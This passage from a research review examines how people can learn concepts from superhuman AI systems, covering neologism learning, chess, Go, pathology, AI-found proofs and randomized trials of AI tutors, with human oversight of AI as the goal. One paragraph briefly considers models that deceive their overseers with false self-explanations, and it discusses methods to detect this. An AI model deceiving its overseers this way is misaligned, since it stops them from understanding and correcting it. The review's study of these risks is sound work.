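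With random images, highlighting added about 12 points on both the eye scans and the Chinese characters, but only 2 on the butterflies. Choosing the images as well raised the score on the eye scans to 72%. On the Chinese characters, EXPLAIN did worse than random images with highlighting. Its fourth image was so unusual that most learners got it wrong, which may have misled them about that character. Mac Aodha and colleagues then asked 51 people to group the characters by appearance, and replaced the network's measure of similarity with one based on those groupings. EXPLAIN's score rose to 65%. However, they had also rated the clarity of the explanations by hand, and the version without highlighting gained only about 1 point from the new similarity measure, so much of the improvement may have come from choosing better explanations.

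*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested the role of similarity more directly. The researchers arranged items on a grid so that nearby items tended to share a label, and gave teacher and learner different arrangements. A machine teacher revealed one labelled example per class, and 480 people guessed the remaining labels. A teacher that made no errors but had an alignment of only 0.3 with the learner's arrangement produced about the same results as one that mislabelled 40% of items but had an alignment of 0.8. The task was artificial and had only one round of teaching, and the researchers varied the error rate by calculation afterwards. Even so, the result suggests that a superhuman model could choose poor examples because it groups cases differently from people.

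How people choose teaching examples may help in designing these lessons. Qiu and colleagues asked 24 adults to pick one, two or three pictures to teach someone about an invented species whose members varied smoothly between two extremes. With one picture, the most common choice was the midpoint, at only 26% of choices. With two, it was both extremes, and with three, both extremes and the midpoint. Rules that favored sets representing the whole range, or that balanced this with diversity, predicted these choices better than a rule that favored the most typical members. Like that last rule, a lesson made only of the strongest examples of a machine concept could show nearly the same case several times. But Qiu and colleagues did not test whether anyone learned better from the examples people chose.

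Contrasting pairs can teach differences that even experts struggle to describe. In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) generated such pairs with an image model. Like Carter and Nielsen with fonts, they subtracted one category's average from the other's to find a direction. They then moved an image along that direction to generate a new version, reusing a record of the original's details to keep everything else the same. For two types of simulated black hole, known as MAD and SANE, the altered images highlighted differences that black hole experts had not identified before, in how uniform the wisps of light were and how prominent the bright ring was. People who trained on generated pairs told categories apart significantly better than people who trained on unpaired images.

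The method needs images already sorted into two categories, but for a machine-unique concept, researchers could sort them using the model's own scores. A greater worry is that the difference between the two categories' averages includes anything correlated with the concept. Carter and Nielsen's "more smiling" direction, for example, also made faces more feminine. People could learn the correlated feature instead of the concept and still do well on a test drawn from the same images.

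### Giving the concept a name

People who can recognize a concept still need a way to talk about it. Hewitt and colleagues argue for coining new words, partly because successful words have a useful level of detail. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, while a word as general as "thing" conveys very little. They think descriptions of AI should also fall between these extremes. They doubt that a complete map of a network's circuits would be enough to understand it, since biologists have mapped every neural connection in a small worm and the map alone did not let them understand how its nervous system works. With a word for the concept, people could also ask a model for more or less of it, or for a combination of it and something else.

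People can use the word in a prompt only if the model also responds to it. A language model converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. Neologism learning adds an embedding for the new word and trains only that embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They copied the starting embedding from an unrelated word, then used the new word in each training question to request an answer that showed the concept. They paired each question with one answer that did and one that didn't. Training adjusted the new embedding to make the first answer more likely and to favour it over the second.

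Gemma's answers normally averaged 787 words, and the training answers for "short" averaged 90. The new word closed 105% of this gap, bringing Gemma's answers down to about 55 words. Across seven simple concepts, new words closed an average of 92% of the gap. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent. The model must already have been capable of anything the word brings out, so the word can help people study the model as it is. New words are also an effective way to control a model. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) found that neologisms outperformed a common form of fine-tuning that used the same data and settings.

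Most of these words convey human concepts to a model, but overseers need to learn concepts from the model. In their earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues tried this with a Gemma model's own standard of a good answer. The model answered each question several times and scored its answers, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The model answered effusively when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, and refused when asked for one that was extremely not good. It gave the two kinds of answer average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, when it usually gave a 4. People can learn something about the model from this, but the difference in scores is modest and the preferences are easy to describe in ordinary words.

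### Asking the model for a definition

Once a model has learned a new word, researchers can ask it what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call the answer a self-verbalization. They check it with plug-in evaluation, replacing the new word in the prompt with the synonym or definition and measuring whether it has the same effect.

One of their new words stood for single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, its list included "lack". They then asked the original model for "a lack answer" to various questions, and its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training answers' average of 1.2. Its tiramisu recipe shrank to little more than a list of ingredients. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack"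 a machine-only synonym, a word that has the same effect on models as the new word but looks odd or unrelated to people.

Some other synonyms seem to come from the embedding each word started with in training. The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for answers that overuse "like" started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma offered "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". Plug-in evaluation exposed these last synonyms because they hardly affected how often Gemma used "like". It missed the synonyms for short answers because asking for a "precise" answer happens to shorten Gemma's answers, closing 48% of the gap.

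Longer definitions worked much better on the model. Researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each new word, and a stronger model condensed the replies into an instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 39% for the best single synonyms. The definition of the word for incorrect answers scored 127%, meaning it produced answers even more wrong than the training examples, but it described random words, meaningless strings of characters and refusals. Someone who learned the concept from this definition would look for gibberish and might miss a fluent but false answer.

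A definition can therefore pass plug-in evaluation and still mislead a person. It is a useful hypothesis about the concept, but researchers need to test it by giving it to people and checking whether they can then sort new cases correctly. Park and colleagues found that models sometimes invent more new words when asked about a neologism, which gives the learner more to work out. Better training may improve the definitions. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains the new word with several kinds of question about its meaning, not only in requests for an answer, to help the model understand it more fully.

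### Teaching through dialogue

Unlike a fixed lesson, an interactive system can respond when a learner misunderstands. *Becoming the Expert* (2015) described one that taught people visual categories one image at a time, choosing later images based on the learner's earlier answers. Kim and colleagues propose agentic interpretability, in which a model helps people understand it by explaining, asking questions and offering help unprompted. The model tracks what the learner knows, either implicitly through the conversation or in an explicit record, and uses this to teach within the zone of proximal development, just beyond what the learner can do alone.

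In their hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model teaches a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It introduces a concept called "super_chess_37" and sets puzzles that build up to it while the player asks questions. The real AlphaZero can't talk. If a separate language model did the teaching, its explanations would be guesses about AlphaZero's concept unless researchers checked them against the network, for instance by scoring each puzzle with the concept vector.

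Kim and colleagues acknowledge that conversation is a poor way to get a complete explanation, since it may never touch on an important behaviour. For tasks such as auditing for hidden goals, they would therefore rely on inspecting the model directly, though they see the two approaches as complementary. A conversation also leaves no standard result, such as a diagram, that other people can examine and dispute. They suggest that the model could write a summary at the end for people to check and improve.

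They also concede that models often can't explain their own behavior, much as native speakers can use grammar they can't explain. They suggest that the learner and the model could work out the reasons together, with the learner posing hypothetical cases and comparing the model's responses. This would at least give the learner evidence beyond the model's own account.

Conversational lessons are hard to evaluate, especially when the concept is new to people. Trials of AI tutors on school and university subjects can use tests teachers have already written, but for a machine-unique concept the model may be the only source of correct answers. Kim and colleagues propose testing whether learners can predict how the model would classify new cases. Where the model can't supply those answers, researchers could measure performance on a task, such as a player's chess rating. Kim and colleagues also suggest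 replacing some of the human learners with language models during development to save time and money. The "lack" result is a reason for caution, because a cue that transferred between models made little sense to people. A lesson that works on simulated students could likewise fail with human ones.

The approach depends on a cooperative model, so Kim and colleagues want people to start before severe deception becomes common. For models that might deceive, they propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers suppress or amplify parts of a network while questioning the model about the effects. A false explanation might then conflict with what the researchers observe. But they would have to understand the altered parts well enough to recognize the conflict, and when the concept is new to people, the lesson was supposed to provide that understanding.

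## What experts have learned from superhuman systems

Experts are well placed to learn new concepts from a superhuman system because they already know most of the related ones. There is evidence that they have done so in chess, Go, cancer pathology and theoretical computer science. The chess evidence comes from a study that tested the same people before and after a lesson. In the other fields, the evidence is mostly how experts' work changed after a system's results became available.

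### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tested their AlphaZero concepts on four grandmasters from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. The 2023 version of the study names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh.

Each player first tried to solve 12 or 16 positions, four for each of three or four concepts. The player then studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's chosen moves and the play it expected to follow. In the last phase, the player tried new positions based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned positions to the first or last phase. They never told the players what the concepts were or which positions belonged together. They count 36 to 48 puzzles per player, including the repeats in the second phase, so each player saw only 24 to 32 different positions and had four examples to learn each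 concept from.

| Player | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which matches 7 of 16 positions, but the journal version lists only 15 for that phase.

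All four players improved, but 5 of the 11 extra correct answers came from the first player. The other three together went from 13 of 40 correct (33%) to 19 of 39 (49%). The first player initially solved none of 12 positions, which was probably a little unlucky, and might have done somewhat better the second time even without a lesson.

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero, but that error is too small to be consistent with their own counts. The 13 changes must be whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight above zero and two below. The most even set that fits is five gains of two, three gains of one and two losses of one, which has a standard error of 0.32. The average gain is therefore at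 most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 2% of the time, and a less even set of changes would make the result borderline.

One player went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe in detail. In one of the first-phase positions, the player made the natural move, bringing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square as after the player's move, but the pawn push has weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White is better after this sacrifice if Black's pawn is on h6, but lost if it isn't.

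In another position for the same concept, White quietly moves the queen to d2 and later sacrifices a pawn close to its own king. The grandmaster called this plan "not natural". Schut and colleagues say that the concept seems to involve using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but they concede that it is not immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They compared the concept's vector with those of known concepts and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces. These links help describe the concept but fall far short of a definition that a player could apply.

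The results for concepts on which players did not improve are hard to interpret, because a single mistake changes the score on four positions by 25 percentage points. Schut and colleagues suggest that some positions were harder than others, some concepts may be harder to teach, and players may have been overthinking. The lesson could have encouraged overthinking, since someone who has just studied a dozen surprising moves may reject a sound move because it looks too ordinary.

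The study had no control group that took both tests without the lesson, so some of the gain could come from practice. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the lesson may have primed players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with top players, who look for such moves routinely. But these players had missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves in the first phase, so a general change of approach could still have raised their scores considerably. The researchers could have tested this by including positions in the last phase from concepts that the player had not studied. Equal gains on those positions would have meant that players had learned something about AlphaZero's style instead of the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues trained some of their student programs on random positions for a similar comparison, but they did not make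 an equivalent comparison with people.

They also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. This is a fair measure of skill in the bishop example, where AlphaZero's move is better. But a player could learn to predict AlphaZero's choices without knowing the reasons for them. That would be a serious weakness in an overseer, who would then agree with a system even when it was wrong.

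Schut and colleagues did not test whether the players still remembered the concepts a few weeks later. They acknowledge that the result is limited evidence about ordinary players, who might need a different kind of lesson. For future studies, they suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, because its replies would help them understand why it had rejected their plans.

### Professional Go since AlphaGo

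Go professionals have learned new moves and sequences from superhuman programs. Before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, they learned from an early age to play a shoulder hit on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make that move. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, as saying that the idea is now part of Go knowledge. Silver also says that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard sequences that people play in the corners, then dropped some of them for its own. Professionals studied the new sequences and adopted them in top-level competition.

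This can be true even if, as Hewitt and colleagues think, people have yet to understand the pattern behind move 37. Players can learn that a move works, and roughly when to play it, without being able to state the general pattern.

*Computers and chess masters*, a paper on AI and elite performance, summarizes three studies of how professional play changed. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of individual moves was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Shin and colleagues compared players who had access to such a program with players in the Korean army who did not, and only those with access improved significantly. In their 2023 study, they found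 that moves became more novel after these programs appeared, and that greater novelty was associated with better moves.

The army comparison is the best evidence that access to AI caused the improvement, because both groups lived through the same years and changes in professional Go. But it isn't a randomized trial. Soldiers may also have had less time to practise and fewer strong opponents, and a small group can fail to show a significant improvement even when there is one.

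None of these studies shows what the players learned. A professional who memorizes AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences will play better and more novel opening moves without necessarily understanding them. *Hybrid social learning* reports that human moves have matched the choices of an algorithm like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy AI solutions and keep using them. Copying would explain the figures as well as understanding would. Researchers could distinguish copying from understanding by changing a few stones elsewhere on the board, so that the memorized sequence is no longer best, and seeing whether players notice.

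In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) study how entangled positions become over a whole game, not just in the opening. They treat the board as a network whose nodes are groups of connected stones and areas that both players still contest. To measure the links, they place a stone on a random empty point and use KataGo, an open-source Go program, to estimate how this changes who will own each part of the board at the end. Two parts are strongly linked if they are close together and the same random stones tend to affect both.

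The researchers put the link strengths into a matrix and define "strategic tension" as its largest eigenvalue, λ₁. If a board had only two parts, joined by a link of strength w, λ₁ would equal w. With three parts all linked to one another at that strength, it would be 2w, and with four, 3w. Tension is therefore high when a single move can affect many parts of the board at once. To compare periods, they average the tension at each move across games and add up the averages for the first 200 moves.

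In professional games this total was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the rise to early search-based programs such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006. This explanation is weak because no program beat a professional in an even game on a full-size board until 2015, so professionals had much less reason to copy the early programs. Something else may have started the rise, such as a shift in which countries' players reached the major tournaments. Each four-year period also includes only about 150 games.

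Among players of different ranks, tension is lower in the games of stronger players, so Cerioli and colleagues argue that the rise in tension among professionals reflects more than ordinary improvement. They think professionals learned from AI to keep more of the board unsettled. Some of their other results fit this less well. Professionals after 2016 play slightly closer to the previous move than earlier professionals did, and they touch enemy stones more often. On the researchers' map of playing styles, professionals moved towards the AI programs mainly because their games had more captures. Part of the rise in tension may therefore come from more fighting instead of better coordination across the board.

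Still, tension peaks in the middle of the game, and it is higher there in professional games played after 2016 than in earlier ones. Memorized openings end well before that point, so they cannot fully explain the difference, although they may lead to more complicated positions later.

Professional Go players still find complicated positions difficult. Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if KataGo estimated that it lost more than three points, and considered only games where both sides still had at least a 10% chance of winning. After 2016, professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate was about 5–10% between moves 80 and 150 and approached 15% between moves 170 and 190. Their rate averaged 4.4% over the whole game, compared with 2.1% for a mixed group of AI programs, whose rate stayed low throughout. Fatigue and time pressure could account for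 some of the increase, and using KataGo to identify errors may favour programs that work like it. The analysis also leaves out professionals from before 2016, so it can't show whether people now handle complicated positions better than before.

How long adoption took depends on the measure. Move quality levelled off within two years of the free program's release, which is fast for a profession with centuries of accumulated theory. The rise in tension lasted about a decade if it began in 2008, or at most a few years if AlphaGo caused most of it. Conditions were unusually good because professionals could consult a superhuman program on any position as often as they liked, had a strong incentive to win, and got a clear result from each game. Even so, they seem to have converged on fewer patterns of play.

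### A tissue feature for colon cancer

In one medical case, people learned a feature from a model and then tested it against something other than the model's predictions. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn and colleagues (2021) trained a model to use images of tumour tissue to predict how long patients with stage II or III colorectal cancer would survive, without specifying which features it should look for. Standard clinical information, such as how far the tumour had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the model's risk scores.

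To find out what else the model was using, the researchers cut the images into small patches and grouped them by appearance with a separate image-similarity network. These groups explained 73–80% of the variation in the scores. The group most closely associated with high risk showed clumps of poorly differentiated tumour cells (cells that have lost most of their normal structure) next to fat. The researchers called this the tumour adipose feature, or TAF. People identified it in image patches with 87–95.5% accuracy.

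L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues then tested whether pathologists could use TAF on whole cases (*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, 2023). Two pathologists examined slides from 258 patients at a different hospital and recorded whether TAF was absent, present in one place, in several places or widespread. They found it in 120 patients, and it was widespread in 63 of them.

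Among patients with the same stage of cancer, those with TAF died at about 1.55 times the rate of those without it (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). For widespread TAF, the ratio was 1.87 (1.23 to 2.85). So even when people scored it, TAF helped predict survival beyond what cancer stage could predict. But the intervals are wide, and the lower end of the first is close to 1, which would mean no difference.

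The two pathologists agreed on whether TAF was widespread in 90% of cases. They would have agreed on about two thirds by chance, because most patients did not have widespread TAF. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two readers are too few to show that pathologists in general would agree this well, and L'Imperio and colleagues say more work is needed to establish broadly reproducible scoring.

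Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes this as the first demonstration, to its authors' knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The evidence is better than the chess study's in one important way, because the pathologists' scores were checked against patients' survival. If the model had been wrong about TAF, the scores would probably have had no relation to survival. In the chess study, a grandmaster who learned a bad habit from AlphaZero would still have scored higher on the test.

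The pathologists already knew what tumour cells and fat look like on a slide, so they only had to learn that the two together are a bad sign. Wulczyn and colleagues note that TAF resembles a known pattern in which a tumour has an irregular, invading edge. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared TAF with something similar that other pathologists had noticed by eye, in which tumour cells are in direct contact with fat cells. The similarity makes TAF more likely to be a real biological pattern, though it also makes it less likely that people needed a machine to find it.

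Nobody yet knows why TAF is linked to survival. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest that it may be related to obesity or inflammatory bowel disease, or that fat cells near the tumour may help it grow. They also warn that patients had received different treatments, which a study of past records cannot fully account for. A pathologist can therefore use TAF to judge risk but cannot say when it might mislead. For example, if the link with survival depended on how one hospital treated its patients, TAF could be much less informative at other hospitals, and pathologists there could not tell this from the slides.

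### Simplifying proofs found by AI

In October 2026, computer scientists learned from AI much faster than the Go players and pathologists had. One result concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero, and many results about the difficulty of other problems depended on this hypothesis. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that an OpenAI system had refuted it in work released on October 26. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step,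 and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The AI company Anthropic posted its own refutation that month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal model had found the core algorithm without human input.

Earlier that month, on October 5, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps for n numbers. Researchers had long assumed that no method could lower the exponent of 2. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams explained that an internal Anthropic model had produced a proof that the exponent can be lowered, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. Their method takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers that saves only about 1%, even if each step is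 as fast as in the standard method, so the result is valuable for the idea behind it.

Simplifying a proof is stronger evidence of learning than what the grandmasters did, because a chess player can pick AlphaZero's move for the wrong reason, while shortening a proof requires knowing which steps the conclusion depends on. Strengthening the result requires more understanding, because it means going beyond what the machine supplied. By this measure, Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood the new idea well enough to use it themselves.

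The form of the AI's output probably explains much of the speed. A proof gives reasons using definitions and rules that specialists already know, whereas AlphaZero gives only moves and evaluations, so a player has to guess the reason for a plan from examples. Readers of a new proof may still have to learn a new idea, but they can work towards it from familiar concepts one step at a time. They can also check a simpler version of the proof without relying on the system that produced the original. The Lean proof of the 3-SAT result had already established that the result was true, so researchers could concentrate on why.

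The learners mattered too, because many had spent years on closely related questions. The problems were also famous, and people may take much longer to simplify results that attract less attention, if they do so at all. Researchers working on a simpler proof can also ask AI models for help, so the speed is not purely human. Measuring how much the researchers themselves had learned would require asking them to explain the key idea, or apply it to a new problem, without that help.

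## What randomized trials show AI tutors can add

Most people who oversee AI will need teaching, because they are not grandmasters or complexity theorists who can work out a new idea from a system's output. How much an AI tutor seems to add in a randomized trial depends heavily on what the comparison group gets. People may learn far more from an AI tutor than from an hour of unrelated videos, but no more than from a human tutor or the same exercises without AI.

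### The two-sigma benchmark

In 1984, the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with a personal tutor scored about two standard deviations (two "sigmas") above students in an ordinary class, which puts the average tutored student ahead of about 98% of the class. Schools couldn't afford a tutor for every student, so he asked how they might get the same result more cheaply. Researchers often judge tutoring against his figure, and people who build AI tutors still cite it. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, an account of four AI tutors for pharmacy students, calls the higher scores of students who used one of them "directionally consistent" with Bloom's advantage. But the difference was not statistically significant, and students chose whether to use the tutor.

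Bloom's estimate of two SD came from short experiments by two of his doctoral students, in which the tutored students also took regular tests and corrected their mistakes before moving on. He put the gain from a similar routine in a class without personal tutors at about one SD, so tutoring accounted for only part of the effect. Later research found much smaller effects. In a 2011 review, Kurt VanLehn put the effect of human tutoring at 0.79 SD compared with no tutoring. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that randomized evaluations of tutoring programmes now average about 0.3 SD. That is a more realistic benchmark for AI tutors than Bloom's two SD.

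VanLehn also found that the better tutoring software of the time, which responded to each step of a student's solution, had an effect of 0.76 SD. Software had nearly matched human tutors in such studies long before today's language models, but it was expensive to build. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that developers had to write all the subject knowledge and feedback rules by hand, whereas a language model can act as a tutor after a single prompt.

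### An hour with an AI tutor or a human one

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors and with no tutoring. In the summer of 2026, the researchers recruited 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, to prepare for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. Participants took a 27-question test of either math or verbal skills and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They were then randomly assigned to spend an hour chatting by text with one of 13 AI tutors, talking to a human tutor on a video call, or watching educational videos unrelated to the exam. Afterwards, everyone took a test with new questions and no help.

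People with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than people who watched the videos (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), or about 1.7 more correct answers out of 27. Northcutt and colleagues defined equivalence as a difference of less than 0.25 SD, or 4.09 points. This implies that one SD was about 16.4 points, so the effect of AI tutoring was about 0.38 SD.

This SD measures how much people's improvements varied, while most trials use the SD of the scores. If scores on the two tests are equally spread out and have a correlation of r, the SD of the improvements is √(2(1 − r)) times the SD of the scores. With a correlation of 0.7, for example, the factor is 0.77 and the effect on the usual scale falls to 0.29 SD. Either figure is large for one hour, but people took the second test straight after the lesson, and it closely resembled the first. The video group also did no practice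 questions, so some of the gain may have come from practice alone. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that no group practised without a tutor.

People with AI tutors improved by 0.58 points less than people with human tutors, or about 0.04 SD. The 90% confidence interval ran from −2.18 to 1.03 points, well inside the 4.09-point margin, so Northcutt and colleagues concluded that AI and human tutoring were equivalent. They also showed equivalence for the mathematical test alone, but could not show it for the verbal test, where people with human tutors improved more on average in all three topics.

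Tutoring by Google's Gemma 4 31B cost 6.7 cents per session, or about half a cent for each percentage point that people improved. Human tutoring cost $4.81 per point, or 918 times as much. The human figure assumes a rate of $75 an hour, taken from one test-preparation company's price list, while the AI figure covers only the cost of running the model.

The ratio also counts improvement that the tutors did not cause. The reported costs imply that people improved by about 13 points with Gemma and 15.6 with a human tutor. Since AI tutors as a group beat the videos by only 6.15 points, people would probably have made more than half of this improvement without a tutor. Counting only the improvement due to tutoring would shrink Gemma's advantage, though it would probably still be several hundredfold. The evidence that Gemma alone matches human tutors is also weaker than the evidence for AI tutors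 as a group. Gemma only narrowly passed its equivalence test (p = 0.044), and the researchers tested each tutor separately without correcting for the number of tests.

The AI tutor in the trial made learning cheaper but not faster, since people learned no more in their one hour with it than with a human tutor. Suppose an overseer needs 40 hours with a human tutor to learn a set of concepts. If this result carried over, they would also need about 40 hours with an AI tutor, but the cost would fall from $3,000 to less than $3. An organization could then train hundreds of overseers at once, without any of them having to wait for a tutor.

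### AI help for human tutors

Some trials have kept a human tutor in charge of the conversation. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi, 2025) studied 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. The students practised mathematics on Eedi's platform, which offered help when they got the first question in a unit wrong. Some students always received a pre-written hint. The others were randomly assigned each time to a text chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Human tutors checked each LearnLM message before the student saw it and approved 74% unchanged.

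| Help after a mistake | Same question, second try | At least one correct answer after the help | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column is the best measure of learning, because students answered a new problem on a new topic without help. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors on this measure was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from −1.4 to 12.4 and an estimated 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. The trial compared human tutors with AI to human tutors without it, so it does not show how well LearnLM would have done unsupervised. Supervisors most often edited its messages to adjust the pace, because it sometimes kept asking questions after a student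 had lost patience.

The table also shows that testing people right after helping them can be misleading. Students who had chatted with LearnLM did 28 points better than students who had been given a hint when they retried the same question, but only 10 points better on the next topic. An overseer who correctly reassesses a case just after discussing it with a tutor may likewise do much worse on the next case.

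Tutor CoPilot, a tool from Stanford University, gives human tutors three suggested replies to use, edit or regenerate. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, researchers tested it in spring 2024 with 1,000 elementary school students learning mathematics by text chat. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic than other students. The gain was up to 9 points for students of lower-rated and less experienced tutors. Tutors with the tool asked students to explain their thinking more often, while the others relied more on generic encouragement. The tool may therefore have helped weaker tutors teach more like good ones. If so, it would help an organization with few experienced teachers more than one whose teachers are already good.

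### An AI tutor instead of a class

A Harvard physics trial provides the best evidence that an AI tutor built on a language model can make learning faster. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports on 194 undergraduates who studied surface tension and fluid flow in two consecutive weeks. Each student learned one topic from an AI tutor and the other in class, in random order. The class was already good, with students working on problems together and the instructor giving feedback. Students learned significantly more with the AI tutor, and in less time. Oreopoulos and Low describe the gain on a test right after the lesson as roughly double the gain from the class.

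The tutor took a lot of preparation. According to the broadcaster KQED, students worked on the same activities as in class, and Kestin gave the model the feedback notes he had planned to use there. He also told it to have students try a problem before it revealed the answer.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from AI, because any personal tutor lets a student skip what they know and spend longer on what they don't, which is hard to do in a class of thirty moving at roughly one pace. A human tutor might have saved as much time, and the GRE results suggest that one would have done about as well. An AI tutor could still save time for an organization that now trains its overseers in classes. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), the researchers recommended the approach for introducing difficult material, which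 would leave class time for skills such as advanced problem-solving. The trial covered only two lessons and tested students immediately, so it's unclear whether the advantage lasts.

### The same exercises without AI

Oreopoulos and Low ran a much longer trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the online learning organization Khan Academy. Over two school years, 18 middle schools in Tennessee used it in daily sessions for students who were behind in mathematics. They randomly chose which grades in each school practised on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software. Students in the Khanmigo grades averaged 5.7 hours of practice in the first year and 10.8 in the second.

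Their mathematics scores rose about 0.06 SD more per school year than those of the other grades, and about 0.08 SD more in the second year. These averages include students who had caught up and left the sessions. For students who took part throughout the second year, the estimated gain was 0.14 SD. At about $15 per student, even a small gain may be worthwhile, but these gains are far below the 0.3 SD average for human tutoring programmes.

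The AI may have contributed none of the trial's gain, which works out to about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without AI estimated gains of 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 in classrooms that used the time most efficiently. Students were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with how rarely students messaged Khanmigo.

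A trial in the same school district directly tested what AI adds. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 middle-school students one class period of mathematics practice on a platform called NUMI. All students had videos, exercises and worked solutions, and a random half also had an AI tutor that offered hints and guided them through their mistakes. Separately, the researchers randomly assigned half of the students to a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before they could move on. About a week later, everyone took a test with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on one they had not.

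Under the mastery rule, the AI tutor made students 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a wrong answer, but they took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. A week later, 40.2% of students with the tutor correctly answered the question on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% of students without AI. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6.5% of the time. The effect was only about 0.06 SD, because one SD is about 49 percentage points for a question that just under 40% of students answer correctly.

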